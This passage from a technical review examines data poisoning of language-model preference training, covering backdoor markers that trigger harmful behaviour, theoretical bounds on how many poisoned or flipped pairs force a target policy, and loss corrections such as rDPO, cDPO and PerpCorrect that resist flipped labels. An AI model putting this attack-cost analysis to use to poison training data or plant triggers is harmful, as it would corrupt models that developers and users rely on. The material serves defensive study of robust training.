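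But IPO's behaviour on ordinary prompts moved furthest from that of the clean model. The benchmark reports this as a stealth score, which is 100 minus the average shift, and IPO scored 88.39 against DPO's 93.50. Nearly all of the difference came from helpfulness, but the score doesn't show whether the ordinary responses became more or less helpful. If they became less helpful, IPO would have spread the damage to ordinary users instead of preventing it, and the marker itself would account for only about 8 of the 30 points that IPO lost on marked prompts, compared with 25 of 37 for DPO.

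The evidence for IPO is stronger on harmlessness, where its attack success was 6.9 points lower than DPO's and its behaviour without the marker changed little. But IPO's finite target could explain this result without any special resistance to wrong labels, because if IPO moves the policy less than DPO does, there is less for the attack to undo.

The choice of base model may matter more than the choice of loss. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 models on UltraFeedback with 5% of the pairs corrupted. Average attack success ranged from 13 to 33, a spread almost three times as wide as the gap between IPO and DPO. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

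An attack can also affect a wider group of prompts than the attacker corrupted. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with markers from a natural sequence, the attack carried over to later members of the sequence that weren't in the training data. The model's helpfulness score was about 63 with harmless markers and between 28 and 32 with these unseen ones. The relevant group for the local flip rate is therefore all the prompts the model treats as one kind, and a developer who searches the data for one exact marker may underestimate the group's size.

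### How many added pairs force a target policy

The experiments leave open whether RLHF or DPO is harder to corrupt when the attacker uses the best possible attack on each, but theory can address this question. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adds preference pairs to the dataset to make the trained policy match a chosen target. They derive bounds on how many pairs the attacker needs.

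The reward model is linear and the policy is log-linear, as in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues. Both training losses include an extra penalty with strength λ, which pulls the reward weights towards zero in RLHF and the policy's weights towards those of the reference model in DPO. The added pairs have to overcome this pull.

Each pair can contribute only a limited amount. If the target gives a pair a margin of x, its contribution is x / (1 + e^x). This is small when x is small, because the pair has little leverage, and small again when x is large, because the model already fits the pair. The maximum is 0.278, at a margin of about 1.28. If the dataset is otherwise empty and the target has to be matched exactly, the number of pairs the attacker needs is therefore about

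RLHF: λ · (length of the target reward weights)² / 0.278

DPO: λ · (distance between the target and reference policy weights)² / 0.278

If λ is 1 and the target policy is at a distance of 10 from the reference model, the attacker needs about 360 pairs under DPO. Under RLHF, the attacker needs only 4 pairs if the reward model uses the same features and β is 0.1, because reward weights of length 1 are then enough to move the policy the same distance.

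For a dataset that already contains n pairs, Nika and colleagues compare the most pairs an optimal attack on RLHF could need with the fewest it could need on DPO. In their single-response setting, and again without the allowance for a near miss, the bounds are

RLHF: at most (λ · length² + 2n · length) / 0.278

DPO: at least λ · distance² / 0.278 − n

The DPO bound grows with the square of the distance between the target and the reference model. The paper concludes that the larger this distance is, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference model under attack, relative to RLHF.

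The bounds support this conclusion only for very distant targets or small datasets. With 1,000 existing pairs in the same example, the attack on RLHF needs at most about 7,200 added pairs, but the lower bound for DPO is −640, which is uninformative because an attacker can't add fewer than zero pairs. DPO's lower bound doesn't exceed RLHF's upper bound until the distance reaches about 200. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the DPO bound is uninformative when the existing dataset is large, but argue that real attackers usually want a policy very different from the reference model.

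The result also depends on the extra penalty. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it has no λ term, and with λ = 0 the lower bound for DPO is below zero for every target, so the theorem doesn't show that standard DPO is harder to corrupt. The penalty also explains the 360-to-4 gap in the example, because the same λ applies to reward weights in RLHF and to policy weights in DPO, and the policy weights there are ten times larger.

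The linear assumptions leave out much of what happens in a language model. The theory uses fixed features, while real networks learn features during training, including whether a marker matters. The theory also lets the attacker create a pair with any feature difference, but a real attacker has to find text that produces it. Finally, it assumes exact training, which excludes early stopping and PPO's failure to find the best policy. Nika and colleagues leave non-linear models and attacks that only flip existing labels to future work.

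So their conclusion doesn't directly contradict the experiments in which DPO looked fragile. A few hundred marked pairs can make a network behave badly on marked prompts without bringing its behaviour on all other prompts close to a chosen target.

### Results from 2026 on flipping existing labels

Yang and colleagues study label flipping in log-linear DPO. The attacker can flip existing labels but cannot create new pairs, so some target policies cannot be reached. They show that reaching a target takes at least G / (2β) flips, where G is the length of the clean loss's gradient at the target policy. G measures how strongly the clean data pull the policy away from the target, and each flip can offset at most 2β of it. They also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These conditions are easiest to meet when the pairs differ in many unrelated ways, because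 few of the flips then reinforce one another.

A small test used 50 pairs of human preferences from Reddit and a target policy built to be reachable by flipping seven labels. Training on the flipped data produced a policy 0.224 away from the clean one, measured as the total absolute difference in probabilities, and about 0.012 away from the target. Seven flips out of 50 is 14%, and random flips at that rate would leave the ranking of most responses intact.

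Pathmanathan and colleagues observed that a smaller β made language models more vulnerable to flipped labels. The lower bound seems to suggest the opposite, since each flip has less effect on the gradient when β is small. The two results are compatible because the bound treats G as fixed, but a smaller β also weakens the gradients of the clean pairs that make up most of G.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests a larger attack, which flips the labels on 48,000 of 160,000 training pairs. When the flips fell on the pairs with the greatest possible effect on the gradient, DPO's policy had a KL divergence of 0.155 from the clean policy. Removing the highest-impact pairs before training cut this to 0.018. The researchers present the 30% flip rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

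Both 2026 papers test DPO but not PPO. However, Yang and colleagues show that flipping a label also shifts the gradient of a linear reward model by a constant vector, so an attacker could plan flips against the reward-modeling stage of RLHF in a similar way. How much of the damage would reach a policy trained with PPO depends on the responses the policy samples, which their analysis doesn't cover.

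## Whether noise correction closes the gap

With 40% of labels flipped in the Golden HH experiment, correcting DPO's loss function for noise raised its reward accuracy from 53% to 90%, level with a reward model that had the same correction. On that dataset, then, DPO's poor performance on flipped labels wasn't an unavoidable result of training directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The same correction fails on harder data and on flips that aren't random, so this conclusion can't be generalized to every dataset.

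### Two corrections to the loss

Both standard corrections use the flip rate ε to combine DPO's loss on a pair, f(h), and its loss on the same pair with the label swapped, f(−h).

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It mixes the loss with its swapped copy:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · f(h) + ε · f(−h)

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the swapped copy and rescales the result:

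rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) · f(h) − ε · f(−h) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes the flips cancel on average. Let h be the margin under the right label. The part in square brackets is then

- (1 − ε) · f(h) − ε · f(−h) if the label survived, which has probability 1 − ε
- (1 − ε) · f(−h) − ε · f(h) if the label was swapped, which has probability ε
- [ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] · f(h) + 0 · f(−h) = (1 − 2ε) · f(h) on average

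Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves f(h), the loss on the right label. Statisticians call such a loss unbiased.

cDPO doesn't have this property. The same calculation gives its swapped term an average weight of 2ε(1 − ε), so with unlimited data it has the same solution as plain DPO at a higher flip rate: 32% instead of 20%, or 48% instead of 40%. For a pair on which all annotators agree, the best margin at ε = 0.4 falls from 0.41 to 0.08. What cDPO offers is protection against memorising. If a pair has only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while cDPO's is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 0.41 at ε = 0.4. This limits the damage from a wrong label in much the same way as IPO's target.

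Because f(−h) equals f(h) + h, both losses simplify. cDPO is the DPO loss plus εh, which penalises the margin, and rDPO is the DPO loss minus εh/(1 − 2ε), which rewards it. The table shows how these terms change each pair's pull at ε = 0.4, where m is the margin in favour of the better response. The averages are for 60 clean and 40 flipped pairs.

| Loss | Clean, m = 0 | Flipped, m = 0 | Average, m = 0 | Clean, m = 2 | Flipped, m = 2 | Average, m = 2 |
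|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.28 |
| cDPO | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| rDPO | 2.50 | −2.50 | 0.50 | 2.12 | −2.88 | 0.12 |

rDPO's averages of 0.50 and 0.12 are exactly what DPO would produce on clean labels. The ratio between clean and flipped pairs also changes. At a margin of 2, a flipped pair pulls about seven times as hard as a clean one under DPO, but only 1.4 times as hard under rDPO. Labels therefore keep nearly equal weight throughout training, as they do under DPO only at the start. Im and Li's guarantee for short training depends on this early period of nearly equal weights, so rDPO may resist memorisation by prolonging it.

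rDPO has no safeguard once the model starts memorising flipped pairs, though. If the model can fit a flipped pair separately from the others, rDPO's loss on that pair falls without limit, and at ε = 0.4 the pair's gradient weight never drops below 2. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that rDPO updates more aggressively than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. They rely on the correctly labelled majority to outweigh these updates.

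### The flip rate and the error bound

A developer using rDPO has to supply the label-flip rate ε, usually by trying several values on clean validation data. If the true rate is 40% and the developer enters 30%, the average loss is the same, up to scale, as that of plain DPO with 25% of labels flipped, so much of the noise remains. Entering too high a value is worse in one respect, because on pairs where annotators agree, the average loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

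The correction also becomes noisier as ε approaches one half. The standard deviation of the loss from a single label is

|h| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

At a margin of 1, this is 0.67 for a flip rate of 20%, 2.4 for 40% and 25 for 49%. At 50% the formula divides by zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward of the rDPO policy falls short of the best policy's by an amount at most proportional to

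√κ / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of weights in the policy and n is the number of pairs. κ measures how poorly the reference model's responses cover the features that other policies might use, and γ is the smallest slope that σ can have over the allowed margins. rDPO removes the bias that flipped labels cause, but it can't restore the information lost. By the same inverse-square rule, keeping the same guarantee therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

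The bound assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model except for random flips at a known rate below one half. It also assumes that the policy is log-linear, with bounded features and weights, and that the reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. For neural networks, the bound on the estimated weights has an extra term that more data doesn't remove. Chowdhury and colleagues don't prove a corresponding lower bound for plain DPO, so the theorem doesn't show that DPO needs the correction.

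The same construction works for other losses. Applied to IPO, it gives

( h − 1 / (2(1 − 2ε)) )² plus a constant

which only raises the target from 0.5 to 0.83 at ε = 0.2, or to 2.5 at ε = 0.4. This is equivalent to multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, so a developer who tunes β for IPO on clean validation data can already get the full effect of the correction. Applied to the reward model's loss, the two corrections give conservative PPO (cPPO) and robust PPO (rPPO). PPO itself doesn't change in either one.

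### Corrected accuracy on Golden HH

Kong and colleagues tested both corrections and their own relabelling method, PerpCorrect, on the Llama-2 model. The table gives the average reward accuracy in percent. As before, the PPO columns describe the reward model, not a policy trained with it.

| Correction | DPO, 20% flipped | DPO, 30% | DPO, 40% | PPO, 20% flipped | PPO, 30% | PPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
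| None | 82.62 | 68.50 | 53.15 | 92.71 | 90.21 | 86.29 |
| Conservative | 90.85 | 83.23 | 65.60 | 93.63 | 90.62 | 88.02 |
| Robust | 95.22 | 93.90 | 90.45 | 93.73 | 92.05 | 90.62 |
| PerpCorrect | 96.24 | 95.53 | 94.92 | 94.04 | 93.99 | 93.17 |

When 40% of the labels were wrong, the reward model's accuracy lead over DPO shrank from 33 points to 22 with the conservative correction and to 0.2 with the robust one. The gap between the robust versions, rPPO and rDPO, is uncertain by a few points because rPPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Even so, rDPO scored 4 points higher than the uncorrected reward model.

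This shows that a language model's word-by-word probabilities can represent the general pattern in Golden HH, and that 12,066 pairs are enough to learn it even when 40% of the labels are wrong. DPO's poor result must therefore come from something in the way plain DPO trained on those pairs. The uneven weighting of clean and flipped pairs is a likely cause, but it can't be the whole cause, because the uncorrected reward model weights its pairs by the same formula and still reached 86%. The weighting may do harm only when the network memorises easily, as a policy might at this learning rate.

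The reward model also reached 86% without any information about the flips, whereas the corrections need a flip rate, which Kong and colleagues say developers estimate by cross-validation with clean pairs. A developer who has no clean pairs and doesn't suspect wrong labels would still have done much better with the reward model on this dataset, at least by this measure.

cDPO's partial success fits its design. Shrinking the margins costs nothing in reward accuracy, while limiting memorisation helps. At 40% flips, however, the margin that separates right from wrong under cDPO is tiny, and small errors in training can reverse it.

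### Relabelling by perplexity

PerpCorrect changes the data and leaves the loss alone. It uses perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text probable. For each pair, Kong and colleagues compute

log perplexity of the chosen response − log perplexity of the rejected response

If a model has learned people's preferences, the log perplexity of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one should be negative for a clean pair and positive for a flipped one. For example, a chosen response with a perplexity of 12 and a rejected one with a perplexity of 8 give a difference of 0.41 (using natural logs), which suggests that the label is wrong.

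An untuned model can't make this distinction. Kong and colleagues measured the average difference for 14 open models on existing datasets, and for every model it was slightly negative on Anthropic's dialogues but slightly positive on SHP, a set of Reddit answers. They therefore first train a copy of the language model, the surrogate, with DPO on a small set of clean pairs.

The surrogate then measures every training pair. Swapping a label reverses the sign of the difference, so clean and flipped pairs should form two mirror-image bell curves. Kong and colleagues fit the two curves to the combined data, which also gives an estimate of the flip rate, and treat the point where they cross as the threshold. Pairs above it have their labels swapped. (The printed algorithm has this comparison the wrong way round, but the definitions make the intention clear.)

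When the surrogate is trained on the clean pairs alone, the curves overlap too much for reliable detection. The method therefore retrains it on the clean pairs plus the training pairs with the most extreme differences, after correcting those that look flipped. It repeats this for five rounds, adding another 2% of the training data each time, and keeps the relabelled dataset whose curves overlap least.

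With the relabelled data, the order of the four methods at 40% flips changes completely:

| Method | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 61.64 | 97.56 |
| DPO | 53.15 | 94.92 |
| SLiC | 58.59 | 94.61 |
| PPO (reward model only) | 86.29 | 93.17 |

The reward model drops from first to last, although it trails DPO and SLiC by about the size of the standard deviations. Kong and colleagues suggest that IPO comes first because few wrong labels remain and IPO does well when noise is low. IPO's 97.6% fits this explanation because it is close to the 98.1% IPO reached with 10% of labels flipped.

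Relabelling needs few clean pairs. When 40% of labels were flipped, DPO's accuracy after relabelling was 81% with 10 clean pairs, 94% with 30, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. Relabelling roughly doubled the total running time, from 12 hours to about 24. The results on Golden HH may overstate how well the method works, since a surrogate might learn the difference in style between the dataset's chosen and rejected responses from a few dozen examples.

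PerpCorrect is a less clear test of the explanations than rDPO because its surrogate is a second network that evaluates the pairs before the policy trains on them, much as a reward model does. PerpCorrect's success is compatible with the idea that a separate model filters out errors. But the surrogate is itself a language model trained with DPO, so such a model doesn't need a reward model's single-number output.

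### Harder data

Kong and colleagues also applied the corrections to phi-2 on OASST1, where neither change to the loss helped at high flip rates. The table gives reward accuracy in percent.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.94 | 67.30 | 63.95 | 71.34 |
| 20% | 62.61 | 61.44 | 59.47 | 69.04 |
| 30% | 58.44 | 54.87 | 56.45 | 68.27 |
| 40% | 52.42 | 49.21 | 45.20 | 68.49 |

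rDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate. Its 45.20% at the highest rate is below chance, but the standard deviation was 6.6 points, so the model may simply have learned nothing. The choice of model doesn't explain the failure, because phi-2 reached 84.55% with rDPO on Golden HH at the same flip rate.

Two weaknesses of rDPO could account for this. OASST1 has a weak general pattern, so the model gains less from nearly equal weights and has more opportunity to memorise, and rDPO keeps training on labels the model has memorised. The flip rate is also harder to tune. If the validation set had about 50 pairs, as for PerpCorrect, accuracy measured on it would have a standard error of about 7 points, larger than most of the differences between the methods in the table.

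PerpCorrect's accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%, so direct training can also withstand random flips on difficult data after the labels are repaired. Kong and colleagues didn't train a reward model on OASST1, so it is unknown whether one would have withstood the flips without repair.

### Flips that depend on the pair

rDPO applies one flip rate to every pair, so it can't correct errors that are concentrated in one kind of pair. Xu and colleagues designed flipping-aware DPO, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, for this case. Let p be the policy's predicted probability that the label is right, σ(h), and ε_x the estimated flip probability of this pair. The loss is

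−log( (1 − ε_x) · p + ε_x · (1 − p) )

The model's prediction thus goes through the same flipping process as the labels before the loss compares the two. Chowdhury and colleagues considered this formula with a single ε and rejected it as biased, but Xu and colleagues prove that it has the same minimizer as on clean data if the flip probabilities are right. The loss also gives less weight to labels that the model firmly contradicts. At ε = 0.4, the gradient from a flipped pair falls from 0.10 to 0.05 as the model's margin against the label rises from 0 to 2, while under DPO and rDPO it grows.

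Training alternates between the policy and the logistic model that estimates ε_x, and the order affects accuracy. On Golden HH with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99% when the logistic model got a head start from what the policy had learned early in training, and 77 to 85% when it didn't. This fits the view that DPO learns the right pattern first and the wrong labels later.

The table gives reward accuracy, then win rate against the starting model, both in percent, when 40% of labels are flipped according to features of the pair.

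| Model and dataset | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | 58.6 / 26.9 | 60.9 / 49.1 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 / 56.1 | 65.7 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.2 / 34.6 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

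rDPO's accuracy on Golden HH was 57% in this experiment, compared with 90% in the Llama-2 experiment with random flips. The models differ, but the type of flip probably matters more. Here the local flip rate is 100% for the pairs covered by the flipping rule and zero for the rest. A model that learns both the preferences and the rule perfectly will misrank exactly the share of pairs that the rule covers, whatever single value of ε is used.

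A reward model could learn the same rule, so its 86% under random flips may not hold on such data. Xu and colleagues say their loss works for reward models too, but they didn't test one, and their comparison leaves out IPO and SLiC. The test favoured their method because a logistic model of pair features produced the flips and another detected them, although the detector used only the lengths.

Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of how much the correction improved the models' writing. It overstated the improvement on UltraFeedback, where flipping-aware DPO raised Pythia's accuracy by 19 points over DPO but its win rate by only 5. It understated the improvement on Golden HH with 10% of labels flipped. DPO's accuracy there was still 93.5%, but its win rate had dropped from 87% to 34%, while flipping-aware DPO had a win rate of 89%.

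Afzali and colleagues included IPO when they compared noise-corrected methods under systematic label errors. They flipped labels on harmfulness pairs and scored the trained models' responses, giving more harmful responses higher scores.

| Share of corrupted data | DPO | IPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.76 | 3.38 |
| 10% | 3.64 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 3.60 |
| 15% | 3.67 | 3.57 | 3.28 | 3.96 |

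rDPO went from second best to worst as the corruption increased. Its bonus for larger margins applies to every label, so when the errors share a direction, it strengthens them too. In the test with a bias towards long answers, at 30% noise, rDPO had a win rate of 57%, compared with 45% for IPO and 34% for cDPO. But its answers were also the longest, at 450 tokens on average against IPO's 372, and GPT-4, which judged the comparison, may itself favour length.

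### Corrected reward models and the policies they train

Kong and colleagues describe running PPO with the corrected reward models, but they report only how well those reward models rank test pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in their film-review experiment and measured the final policies, for which the best possible score is 1.

| Correction | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
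| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Correcting the reward model improves the policy. The robust version recovered about three quarters of what PPO had lost from its clean-label score of 0.99. By the same rough estimate as before, the share of negative reviews fell from about 22% to 6%. With rDPO it was about 1%, a level rDPO had reached after 200 of its 1,000 training steps.

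The conservative correction helped PPO and hurt DPO. In DPO, it shrinks the margins that determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, which could explain why cDPO produced fewer positive reviews here even though it improved reward accuracy on Golden HH. Smaller margins should also have weakened PPO's rewards, but cPPO improved on PPO by 0.09. Perhaps the correction kept the reward model from learning large errors that PPO could exploit, but one published run of each method isn't enough to tell.

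Chowdhury and colleagues used the true flip rate in this experiment, which a developer with real labels doesn't know. On Anthropic's dialogues, where they added no flips, they tried assumed flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. They didn't train PPO or rPPO on those dialogues.
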